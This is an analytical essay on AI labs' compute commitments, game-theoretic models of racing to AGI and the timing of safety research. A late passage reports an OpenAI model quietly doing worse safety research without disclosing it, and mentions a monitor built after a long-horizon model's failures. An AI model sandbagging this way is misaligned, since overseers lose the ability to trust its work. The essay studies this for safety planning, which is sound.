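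Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent, and the company attributed this mainly to short-term compute. Had the margin stayed at 19 percent, adjusted profit would have been about $0.8 billion higher. That amount, about 15 percent of the short-term bill, is a better estimate of what Anthropic paid to be able to add compute quickly. It is still rough because price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth, while more efficient chip use raised the margin.

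Much of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX. An unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic probably paid the premium mostly for speed, because SpaceX's chips were already running and other suppliers would have needed a year or more. Between June and October, Anthropic also accepted a longer period in which it could not leave the contract, which suggests that it cared more about keeping the chips than about being able to return them. Any company with more orders than it can fill might do the same, whatever it believes about AGI.

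### Anthropic's $895 billion

By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements that do not fix a dollar amount.

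The first year looks manageable. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would total $68 billion over a year, almost enough to cover the $69.8 billion. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. To meet its commitments through 2030, it would have to spend an average of about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times its current annualized revenue, on top of staff and other costs. Anthropic therefore has to grow, but by far less than tenfold a year.

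Only some of the $895.4 billion is avoidable. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that either carry a right to terminate or depend on conditions that have not yet been met. Anthropic cannot use many of these conditions to cancel. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, and Anthropic would then lose the compute even if it still wanted it. Some of the long contracts require payment even for unused capacity.

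Customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei argued in February that businesses are less fickle than consumers, which would make demand easier to predict. But Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter suggests that even business demand may be hard to forecast over ten years.

The length of the contracts may reflect lenders' requirements more than Anthropic's beliefs. Some suppliers have to borrow to buy chips and build data centres, and they raise the money against their contracts with Anthropic. A lender would want a customer who had promised to pay for years. Anthropic may also have some flexibility that is not written into its contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in the company, so they might prefer renegotiating to pushing it into bankruptcy.

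### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI committed earlier and further ahead of its revenue. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, compared with revenue of $13 billion that year. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030.

The lower figure may not be a large cut. Spending $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years would put $875 billion in the first five, but a growing company would spend less in the early years. If it was a cut, part of the $1.4 trillion was more flexible than the word "commitments" suggests.

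OpenAI still planned to spend about a third more through 2030 than Anthropic has committed to over roughly the same period, despite having less revenue. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, against Anthropic's $11.6 billion, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion. On Amodei's account, a lab that ordered more compute than its customers needed would have this kind of loss. OpenAI could also have such a loss if it had always meant to spend heavily on research and fund it with investors' money.

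Alphabet and Meta have taken the opposite view from Amodei's. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. He said Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in the company. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk. For 2026, Fortune reported planned capital spending of up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. These figures cover all of each company's businesses.

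### Balance sheets or timelines?

The newsvendor rule can explain most of the gap between Alphabet and Anthropic without any difference in their beliefs about AGI. In the example, a lab that unused capacity could bankrupt should order $26 billion of capacity, and one that can absorb the loss should order $32 billion. If spare capacity is also worth 30 cents per dollar to the company's other businesses, the order rises to about $37 billion. Pichai makes the same argument about reusing infrastructure. If growth comes a year late, a lab without savings may not survive, while a rich company pays for a year of underused data centres and then fills them.

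Timelines also affect how much labs build, at least in Zuckerberg's account. He worried that Meta might build as if superintelligence were five years away and see it arrive in three. But Amodei expected something similar in one to two years and ordered computing capacity more cautiously, so short timelines alone do not lead to large orders.

The balance-sheet explanation fits OpenAI badly. OpenAI was losing money and had no profitable parent company, yet it made larger commitments than Anthropic. It may have expected faster revenue growth or given more weight to the risk of losing users to rivals. Its shareholders also had a reason to accept more risk than the rule recommends, because they can lose only what they invested, while suppliers and lenders would bear part of any further loss.

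Anthropic's change during 2026 is better evidence that a lab's finances affect how much computing capacity it commits to. In February, Amodei said the company was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. By November it had $895.4 billion of commitments and far more cash. Amodei's timeline was already so short in February that a change in it could hardly explain the increase. However, rising revenue both strengthened Anthropic's finances and gave it reason to expect more demand, and the two effects are hard to separate.

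A stock offering could help show whether a lab's finances or its expected demand limits its compute orders, because it brings in cash without necessarily revealing anything new about customers. If Anthropic goes public and then orders much more compute while its revenue forecasts stay the same, its finances were probably holding it back. If its orders hardly change, expected demand was probably the limit.

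## Does competition remove the reason to wait?

The firm in the investment-trigger model can wait for a better price because nobody else can take its project, whereas an AI lab that waits may lose its project to a rival. This is like the risk that an opportunity will vanish, except that rivals also react to what the lab does. Economists model this as a *preemption game*, in which each firm compares what it would get by investing first with what it would get by investing second.

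### Leading and following

In the earlier example, a project costs $100 million, and a firm without rivals should not start until the project is worth $200 million. Now suppose that two firms can invest and the first to do so takes the whole market. If both plan to wait until the project is worth $200 million, either can secure the whole gain by investing when it is worth $199 million. The other would then do better to invest at $198 million, and so on. The undercutting stops at $100 million, where investing first brings no gain.

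Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 how rivals undercut each other in this way until leading and following are equally profitable. In the example, competition removes the whole value of waiting even though the project is as uncertain as before. When the project is worth exactly its cost, the right to invest is worth $25 million to a firm without rivals but nothing to either competitor. The result depends on how much the second firm can earn. If it could still earn $20 million from what was left of the market, the undercutting would stop at $120 million.

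Rivals sometimes delay together instead. Suppose that a research project costs $80 million and that the prize for finishing first is worth $240 million today. Next year the prize will be worth either $400 million or $80 million, with equal probability. If one firm starts now, the other follows, but the first has a 55 percent chance of winning. Ignoring interest, starting first gains it $52 million on average. If both wait and start only if the prize has grown, they have equal chances of winning, and each gains $60 million on average. So each firm waits if the other does. If the first to start had a 65 percent chance of winning, it would gain $76 million on average, and both would race.

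Helen Weeds found in 2002 that firms may delay together when the value of the prize is volatile and the research might fail. She compared them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint, an analogy Tan repeats in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). In 2003, Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort studied the same conflict between securing a monopoly and avoiding the cost of a technology that fails. So rivalry can remove the reason to wait, but only if a head start is worth a lot.

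### A disaster that cancels out

Tan applies preemption theory to AGI and adds a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Two players, which could be countries or labs, can each deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. With probability *p* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the first to deploy gets 1 − *S* and the follower gets *S*. With probability 1 − *p* it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The average payoffs are

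Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, because a player that stayed out would suffer just as much. When one payoff is subtracted from the other, *D* disappears. A player therefore prefers leading to following whenever *V* is above

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*).

Deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above

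(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*p*).

Suppose that *I* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and the leader takes everything, so *S* is 0. The first threshold is then 20, whatever the size of the disaster. The second is 120 if *D* is 100, and 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". If *V* is 60 and *D* is 100, for example, deploying first loses 30 on average, but letting the rival deploy first loses 50. A worse disaster widens this region and does not deter the players.

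### What the model leaves out

The model has the form of a real-options model, since *V* follows the same kind of random walk as in McDonald and Siegel. But volatility appears in neither threshold, because both come from comparing payoffs on a single date. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to later research to price the option to wait. The model shows when a player would rather lead than follow, but not how much both players lose because neither waits.

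They may lose a lot. In the model, *p* rises with time spent on safety research, but each additional year adds less. Suppose *p* reaches 50 percent after two years and 75 percent after four, while *V* stays at 60 and *D* at 100. If each player has an even chance of being first, each loses 40 on average when deployment comes after two years and 7.5 when it comes after four.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) does include what a firm learns by waiting. In its model, each of two firms can launch now, which reveals whether its technology is safe, or first spend a period on less conclusive private tests. A firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. If an early launch wins a larger market share, both firms may launch too soon. But if their technologies are similar and private tests reveal little, each may wait, hoping to learn from the other's launch. When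 the technology is likely enough to be unsafe, neither launches early. The danger deters them because each firm is liable for harm that its own product causes, whereas in the AGI model a player suffers the same loss no matter who deploys.

The AGI paper also contains a mistake in algebra. The two thresholds cross at

*D* = *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)),

and the suicide region exists only when *D* is larger than this. Tan instead prints the condition *D* > (*pV*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*)/(1 − *p*), which contains *V* even though neither threshold does. With *I* at 10, *p* at 0.5 and a follower's share of 20 percent, the thresholds cross when *D* is about 6.7. A catastrophe would cost far more than that in a model where deployment costs 10, so the mistake does not undermine the main conclusion.

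A more serious limitation is that *D* cancels only if both players would lose the same amount. If the player that deployed would lose 120 and its rival 100, perhaps because victims could sue, the first threshold would double from 20 to 40. Tan proposes creating such a difference by requiring developers to post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The other proposal is to share the prize. With *D* at 100, the two players together would do best to wait until *V* reached 220, and the follower would need a share of about 45 percent for both to wait that long.

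The players must also be equally likely to deploy safely. Suppose a lab gives itself a 50 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival a 40 percent chance. With *S* at 0, it prefers to lead whenever *V* is above

(*I* − *D*(*p*_self − *p*_rival))/*p*_self.

This threshold is 10 if *D* is 50, and zero if *D* is 100. In the second case the lab would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this additional motive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei and Elon Musk as leaders who have justified racing in roughly this way. The more such a lab fears a disaster, the sooner it deploys. If two labs each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both hurry to deploy.

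The same formula implies that a lab will hold back if it thinks it is less safe than its rival. The size of the disaster, *D*, matters when the labs' chances of avoiding it differ. If a lab gives itself a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 50 percent, its threshold is 50 when *D* is 100 and 275 when *D* is 1,000.

Tan also argues that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimates of *D*. But such a disaster would probably also lower their estimates of *p*. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the first threshold would rise from 20 to 40, because the players would be less likely to collect the prize.

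### When restraint can hold

In all of these calculations, the rival is about to deploy regardless of what the lab does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead model the choice made before the race begins, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025). According to Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

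The earlier payoffs lead to the same result. The table shows a lab's average gain when *V* is 60 and *D* is 100, assuming that neither lab gains or loses if both hold back and that each has an even chance of being first if both race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0 | −50 |
| Lab races | −30 | −40 |

The lab should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. This is a *coordination game*, in which the best choice depends on what each player expects of the other. If *V* were 150, racing against a rival that held back would gain 15, so the lab should race whatever it expected the rival to do. This would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both labs would race and lose 17.5 on average, although both would be better off if both held back.

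The game changes from one kind to the other at *V* = 120, the upper end of the suicide region. So inside that region, the players can hold back if each trusts the other to do the same, and a larger *D* makes this possible over a wider range of values. The two models differ in whether the rival has already decided to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise reports that adding catastrophic risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

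Expectations also matter in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that the firms do not control. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

Suppose, in the model, that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, so that is the safe speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to it, each firm's profit grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster. If the hazard of disaster while development is ahead of safety knowledge is less than 2.5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain restraint. If the hazard is above 10 percent,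 a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so a permanent race is not stable. Between these limits, the firms may end up either racing or holding back.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 0.5 and 2 percent. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that races unnoticed can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard of 3 percent, the model implies that restraint holds only if hidden work is discovered within about 11 months. At a hazard of 5 percent, restraint holds even if discovery takes almost five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could speed up discovery.

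In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a smaller share into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The suicide region follows the same logic, but in this model, if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and putting more resources into safety, its rivals slow down as well.

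One lab's restraint achieves less in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, *N* labs choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. Each lab's research adds to the risk, so a lab that slows down makes itself safer and the disaster does not cancel out. Consider how much a month's delay must lower the total hazard before labs will accept it. If they decided together, the reduction would only have to match the monthly discount rate *r*. A lab deciding alone counts only 1/*N* of the hazard it adds, and it also loses ground to its rivals. It therefore requires a reduction of

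*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the labs' total stake that goes to the winner. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5. With these values, a lab deciding alone requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the market.

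In this example, three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three labs would extend that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would cut their research share to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by binding all three.

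The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set *κ* so that racing labs would choose a 50 percent research share. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead, the reduction a lab requires falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what labs keep without winning, but they may speed up if it is small.

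### What a closer rival does to safety spending

Several of these models say little about how much labs spend on safety. Fudenberg and Koh have safety progress come from outside the firms, and Gan fixes each lab's safety share at 5 percent of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the choice more directly. Labs buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, and a lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

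*A* × (safety compute)^*α* × (performance)^(−*θ*),

where performance is *B* × (performance compute)^*β*. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

If a lab doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so they fall if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues computed how competing labs would behave and found the same threshold. Cheaper compute makes identical labs less safe when *θ* is above it and safer when *θ* is below it. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. With *θ* at 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute then lowers the safety odds by 16 percent, and a lab that doubled its performance compute would need 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep its safety odds unchanged.

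A high *θ* also makes a close race more dangerous. When two labs have similar capabilities, a little more performance can decide who wins, so both cut corners on safety. Helping the weaker lab catch up then increases the danger. Giving one lab compute so cheap that nobody can compete with it makes a disaster very unlikely, because that lab can spend heavily on safety and still win. If *θ* is low, safety reduces performance only a little, and labs keep safety high even when their capabilities are close.

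The table shows what each model implies. Some models vary the number of rivals instead of the gap between them, but adding rivals and narrowing the gap both make it harder for a lab to stay ahead.

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Effect of closer or more numerous rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival will deploy anyway, and both lose the same in a disaster | Safety research ends early once a rival is able to deploy |
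| Abraham and colleagues | Players choose before the race begins | None stated, since the players are always level |
| Choi and colleagues | A launch reveals whether the technology is safe | Less testing if being first pays, more if a firm can learn from its rival's launch |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader that slows down lowers the risk for both | A leader is more willing to pause when its lead is small, if it expects the rival to hold back after catching up |
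| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety draw on fixed resources | A smaller safety share at each firm as more enter |
| Gan | Each lab counts only part of the risk it adds | More capability research, with the safety share fixed |
| Jensen and colleagues | More capable systems may be harder to make safe | Less safety if *θ* is high, little change if it is low |

A rule on safety spending alone might not be enough. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would put the other 75 percent of their compute into capability research, up from 50 percent. If they also had a common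 limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

Judging from the models, most labs with a close rival are likely to cut safety work that delays a release or takes compute from capability research. They are less likely to cut work that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. Ordinary competition for customers probably has the same effect, since a lab losing users has a reason to shorten its tests even if AGI is decades away. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a rival pulls ahead in research without releasing anything. A lab racing for AGI would probably respond as soon as it learned of the rival's progress, while a lab worried only about customers could wait until the rival had a product to sell.

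## When should safety work start, and when does it pay to defer it?

Even a lab without rivals would have to decide when to pay for safety work. If it starts now, it may spend money it can't recover on a danger that turns out not to exist, or on methods that don't suit the systems that eventually arrive. If it waits, AGI may come before the work is ready and cause harm the lab can't undo.

### Sunk costs and permanent harm

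Environmental economists have studied this conflict since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed projects that destroy something irreplaceable. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their argument as a choice between developing a tract of land now and leaving it alone until its value is clearer. Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first decade. In its second, with equal odds, it would either earn $60 million or do $40 million more damage than it earned. Building now gains $20 million on average. Waiting a decade and building only in the good case gains $30 million on average. If the planner waited but had to decide today whether to build after the first decade, the average gain would be only $10 million, so being able to decide with better information is worth $20 million.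 Fisher proves that this value is formally the same as the option to wait in Dixit and Pindyck's theory.

Leaving the valley alone gives up only the dam's early income. Preventing harm usually requires spending, though, and irreversibility can then favour either waiting or acting early. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of power companies that have to install scrubbers to clean their smoke. They can't get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting. But some pollution damage is permanent, so acting early brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

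Deferring a safety project gives a lab time to learn whether the project is needed, but AGI may arrive first. Suppose a project costs $10 million and takes effect at once. There is a 50 percent chance that the danger it addresses is real, in which case AGI will do $60 million of harm without the project. The lab will know in a year whether the danger is real. Ignoring interest, starting now gains $20 million on average. Waiting saves the $10 million if there is no danger, which is worth $5 million on average. But if the danger is real and AGI arrives during the year, the lab misses the project's $50 million net gain. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of AGI within the year is below 20 percent. At a hazard rate of 0.05 per year, that chance is 5 percent and the lab should wait. At 0.5, it is 39 percent and the lab should start now.

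Economists don't agree on a general answer. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs emitting less now, in case the damage is permanent, against spending less on control equipment that may prove useless. According to Pindyck, an earlier model by Kolstad implies that a society that expects to learn quickly should pollute less now if control costs are recoverable, but that the effect can go either way if they are sunk. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that the effect of sunk costs is often larger than the effect of permanent damage. That finding comes from environmental problems, where prevention can mean replacing power stations. It may not hold for AI, because many safety projects are cheap by comparison and the worst outcome is more extreme.

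The prospect of better information can be a reason either to act now or to wait. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a society that consumes a product whose harm depends on the total amount consumed, and ask whether it should consume less today if scientists are about to learn more. Better information will make later precautions more efficient, so society expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its future also becomes less predictable because it depends on what the scientists find, and a cautious society prepares for that by consuming less.

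For a standard family of preferences, whether the prospect of better information calls for more or less caution today depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. It calls for more caution if relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In a numerical example with a value of 0.5, a large improvement in expected information cuts today's consumption of a product from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if society can't remove the product once it has accumulated. So expecting to understand the risks better in a few years doesn't by itself justify either waiting or acting.

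### An illustrative rule for when to start

Suppose now that the lab knows the danger is real but expects safety work to get cheaper, because AI models will do more of the research. A safety project costs *K* today, and its cost falls at a rate *g*. If *g* is 0.7, the cost halves every year. The project's expected benefit *B* is the present value of the harm it would prevent. As before, *r* is the discount rate and *h* is the hazard rate of AGI.

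For each year of waiting, the lab saves at a rate of *gK*. It loses at a rate of (*r* + *h*)(*B* − *K*), because the net benefit comes later and, if AGI arrives first, never comes at all. The lab should start when the loss is at least as large as the saving:

(*r* + *h*)(*B* − *K*) ≥ *gK*, or *B*/*K* ≥ 1 + *g*/(*r* + *h*).

When *r* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.7, the trigger is 5.7 at a hazard rate of 0.05 and 2.2 at 0.5. If the cost fell by only 22 percent a year (*g* = 0.25), the triggers would be 2.7 and 1.4. The hazard rate again adds to the discount rate, as in a model Pindyck describes in which pollution can cause a sudden catastrophe.

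The hazard rate also changes *B*. Suppose the project costs $10 million and would prevent $90 million of harm whenever AGI arrives. At a hazard rate of 0.05, AGI is probably far off, and that protection is worth $30 million today. At 0.5, it is worth $75 million. Safety work is worth more when AGI is likely to arrive early because the harm it prevents would come sooner, whereas a product is worth less because AGI would cut short its income.

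In the slow case, the benefit is 3 times the cost, so the lab should wait about 11 months, until the cost has fallen to $5.3 million. In the fast case, the benefit is 7.5 times the cost, so the lab should start at once. Waiting 11 months raises the gain from $20 million to $21.6 million in the slow case but lowers it from $65 million to $40 million in the fast case. A lab that doesn't know which case it is in therefore does better to start now than to wait 11 months if it gives the fast case more than about a 6 percent chance.

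These calculations include harm to everyone, but a lab would bear only part of it. If it bears a tenth, the benefit to society has to be ten times higher before the lab acts, or 57 times the cost in the slow case and 22 times in the fast case. In the example, the lab would count only $9 million of the $90 million. In the fast case, starting the project now would be best for society, but the lab would wait about 18 months for the cost to fall, with a 53 percent chance that AGI would arrive first.

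Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, or when pollution is global. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a risky new technology across many sectors. In the model, society should adopt the technology gradually while learning about the risks, but firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it inefficiently. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually doesn't fully fix this.

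### Quick work and slow work

The rule so far assumes that safety work takes effect as soon as the lab pays for it. A three-year project has an 86 percent chance of being finished before AGI at a hazard rate of 0.05, but only a 22 percent chance at 0.5. The table compares it with a three-month project, assuming the lab pays the whole cost at the start.

| | Slow case (hazard rate 0.05) | Fast case (hazard rate 0.5) |
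|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing before AGI, three-month project | 99 percent | 88 percent |
| Chance of finishing before AGI, three-year project | 86 percent | 22 percent |
| Value today per dollar of harm prevented, three-month project | 32 cents | 72 cents |
| Value today per dollar of harm prevented, three-year project | 21 cents | 14 cents |
| Harm prevented per dollar of cost needed to start now, three-month project | $18 | $3 |
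| Harm prevented per dollar of cost needed to start now, three-year project | $27 | $16 |

Moving from the slow case to the fast case more than doubles the value of the three-month project and reduces that of the three-year project by about a third. A lab with limited staff should therefore shift people toward quick work when timelines are short, but some slow work is still worth starting. In the fast case, the lab should start a three-year project now if it prevents $20 of harm per dollar spent. If it prevents $10, the project is worth more than it costs, but the lab should still wait for the cost to fall, even though a three-year project started a year from now has only a 14 percent chance of finishing before AGI.

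Google DeepMind concentrates on safety methods that it could apply at short notice, an approach that Shah and colleagues called "anytime" in April 2025. They plan for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence for future work. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a developer has to prepare for severe harm before it has clear evidence that its models could cause it.

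Shah and colleagues' approach to misuse partly avoids this dilemma by testing each model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards only if the tests find any. Suppose a test costs $1 million, safeguards cost $20 million, and one model in five needs them. Protecting every model costs $20 million per model, while testing first costs $5 million on average. Testing first saves money only if the lab can build the safeguards after a worrying result and before any harm occurs, which is why they want to use forecasts of when models will reach each threshold.

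Google DeepMind's choice of methods that work on today's models fits the rule for short timelines. But those methods also protect current products, so a company with no view about AGI might choose them too.

A lab that did only quick work would be unprepared if AGI arrived late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. In March 2026, his 80 percent range put transformative AI 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. On that forecast, a three-year project had about a 90 percent chance of finishing in time. Ord's examples of work that pays off slowly include training students, foundational research and founding a field. He recalls that a decade earlier he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

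Ord also rejects waiting until the date becomes clear, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks that specialists in AI risk may already be betting too heavily on one. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that people can't always defer work aimed at long timelines without losing something. For instance, building up AI safety research in China would probably take a long time whenever it began.

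### Should labs leave safety research to later models?

The main argument for deferring is that AI will soon do the work more cheaply. METR found that Anthropic made progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety research benefits as much as other work, this is close to what the illustration assumes. Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more safety tasks anyway, because people will have very little time to notice and respond to new problems if automated research speeds up AI progress.

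Later models are also better to study. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Because nobody could have collected those failures before the model existed, the episode supports deferring some work until there is a system to learn from, provided that the early failures are small enough to recover from.

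One argument against deferring safety work is that some research has to happen in sequence. If a method needs three year-long experiments, each depending on the results of the last, a lab that starts two years before AGI won't finish, however many AI models it uses. Money is also a poor substitute for time. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that doubling a year's research spending increases that year's progress by only 23 percent. On that assumption, spreading $10 million evenly over ten years yields about five times as much progress as spending it all in one year. AI researchers might get more done in a year by running many experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for the results that later experiments depend on.

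A second difficulty is that AGI may arrive before models that can do safety research have done enough of it. Those models could also do capability research, so using them for safety would sacrifice the most progress toward AGI just when the lab had planned to catch up on safety. A close rival would make it even harder to give up that progress.

The models may also do the work badly or dishonestly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. People can check the results, but checking limits the savings. Suppose human checking makes up 30 percent of a project's cost today and never gets cheaper, while the cost of everything else halves each year. The total falls to 65 percent of today's cost after one year and 48 percent after two, but never below 30 percent.

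The case for deferring survives these replies, but they identify work that a lab should do first. A lab that wants to hand safety research to its models needs reliable ways to tell whether the models are doing it properly. Developing those methods now creates a growth option, since only a lab that has them can safely use cheap AI research later. A lab has much better reason to defer work on a speculative risk that depends on the design of some future system.

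### How fast should a safety budget run down?

Cook and Corlouer put these considerations into a model of a single philanthropic funder that can spend money on safety research or on influence over AI developers, or save it. More research and influence make a good outcome more likely if AGI arrives. The relationship is S-shaped, so the first dollars raise that likelihood only a little, later ones raise it much more, and the last ones again raise it only a little. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

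| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| Medium | 30 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| Hard | 35 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual funders were spending at most 3 percent. The funder in the model should spend faster than that, even with savings assumed to grow by 20 percent a year at first. The date of AGI matters most when the problem is hard. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 has to spend what it has, whereas one with decades to go can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

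In the model, a funder that could spend 10 percent of its money during a six-month warning just before AGI would achieve 36 percent more than one that got no warning. The prospect of a warning also raised early spending, which is slightly surprising because a warning might seem to be a reason to save. This suggests that last-minute work is most useful to a funder that has already prepared.

The direction of these results is more believable than the percentages. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of available money was based on $32.3 billion, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the article appeared. With less money, the best strategy in the model is to save more. The model also assumes that safety research and AI capabilities are independent,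 which leaves out the strongest argument for deferring. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* answers "Yes. Maybe." to whether short timelines call for faster spending. It uses a different model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even with aggressive timelines.

Unlike this funder, a lab can influence when AGI arrives, so working out how it should divide its chips requires a fuller model of computing power.

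### Slowing the technology

If a lab or a regulator halves the hazard rate from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that a three-year safety project finishes in time roughly doubles, from 22 to 47 percent. But slower progress also delays the models that would make safety research cheaper. If *g* halves as well, the trigger in the illustration falls only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the slowdown barely changes when the lab should start.

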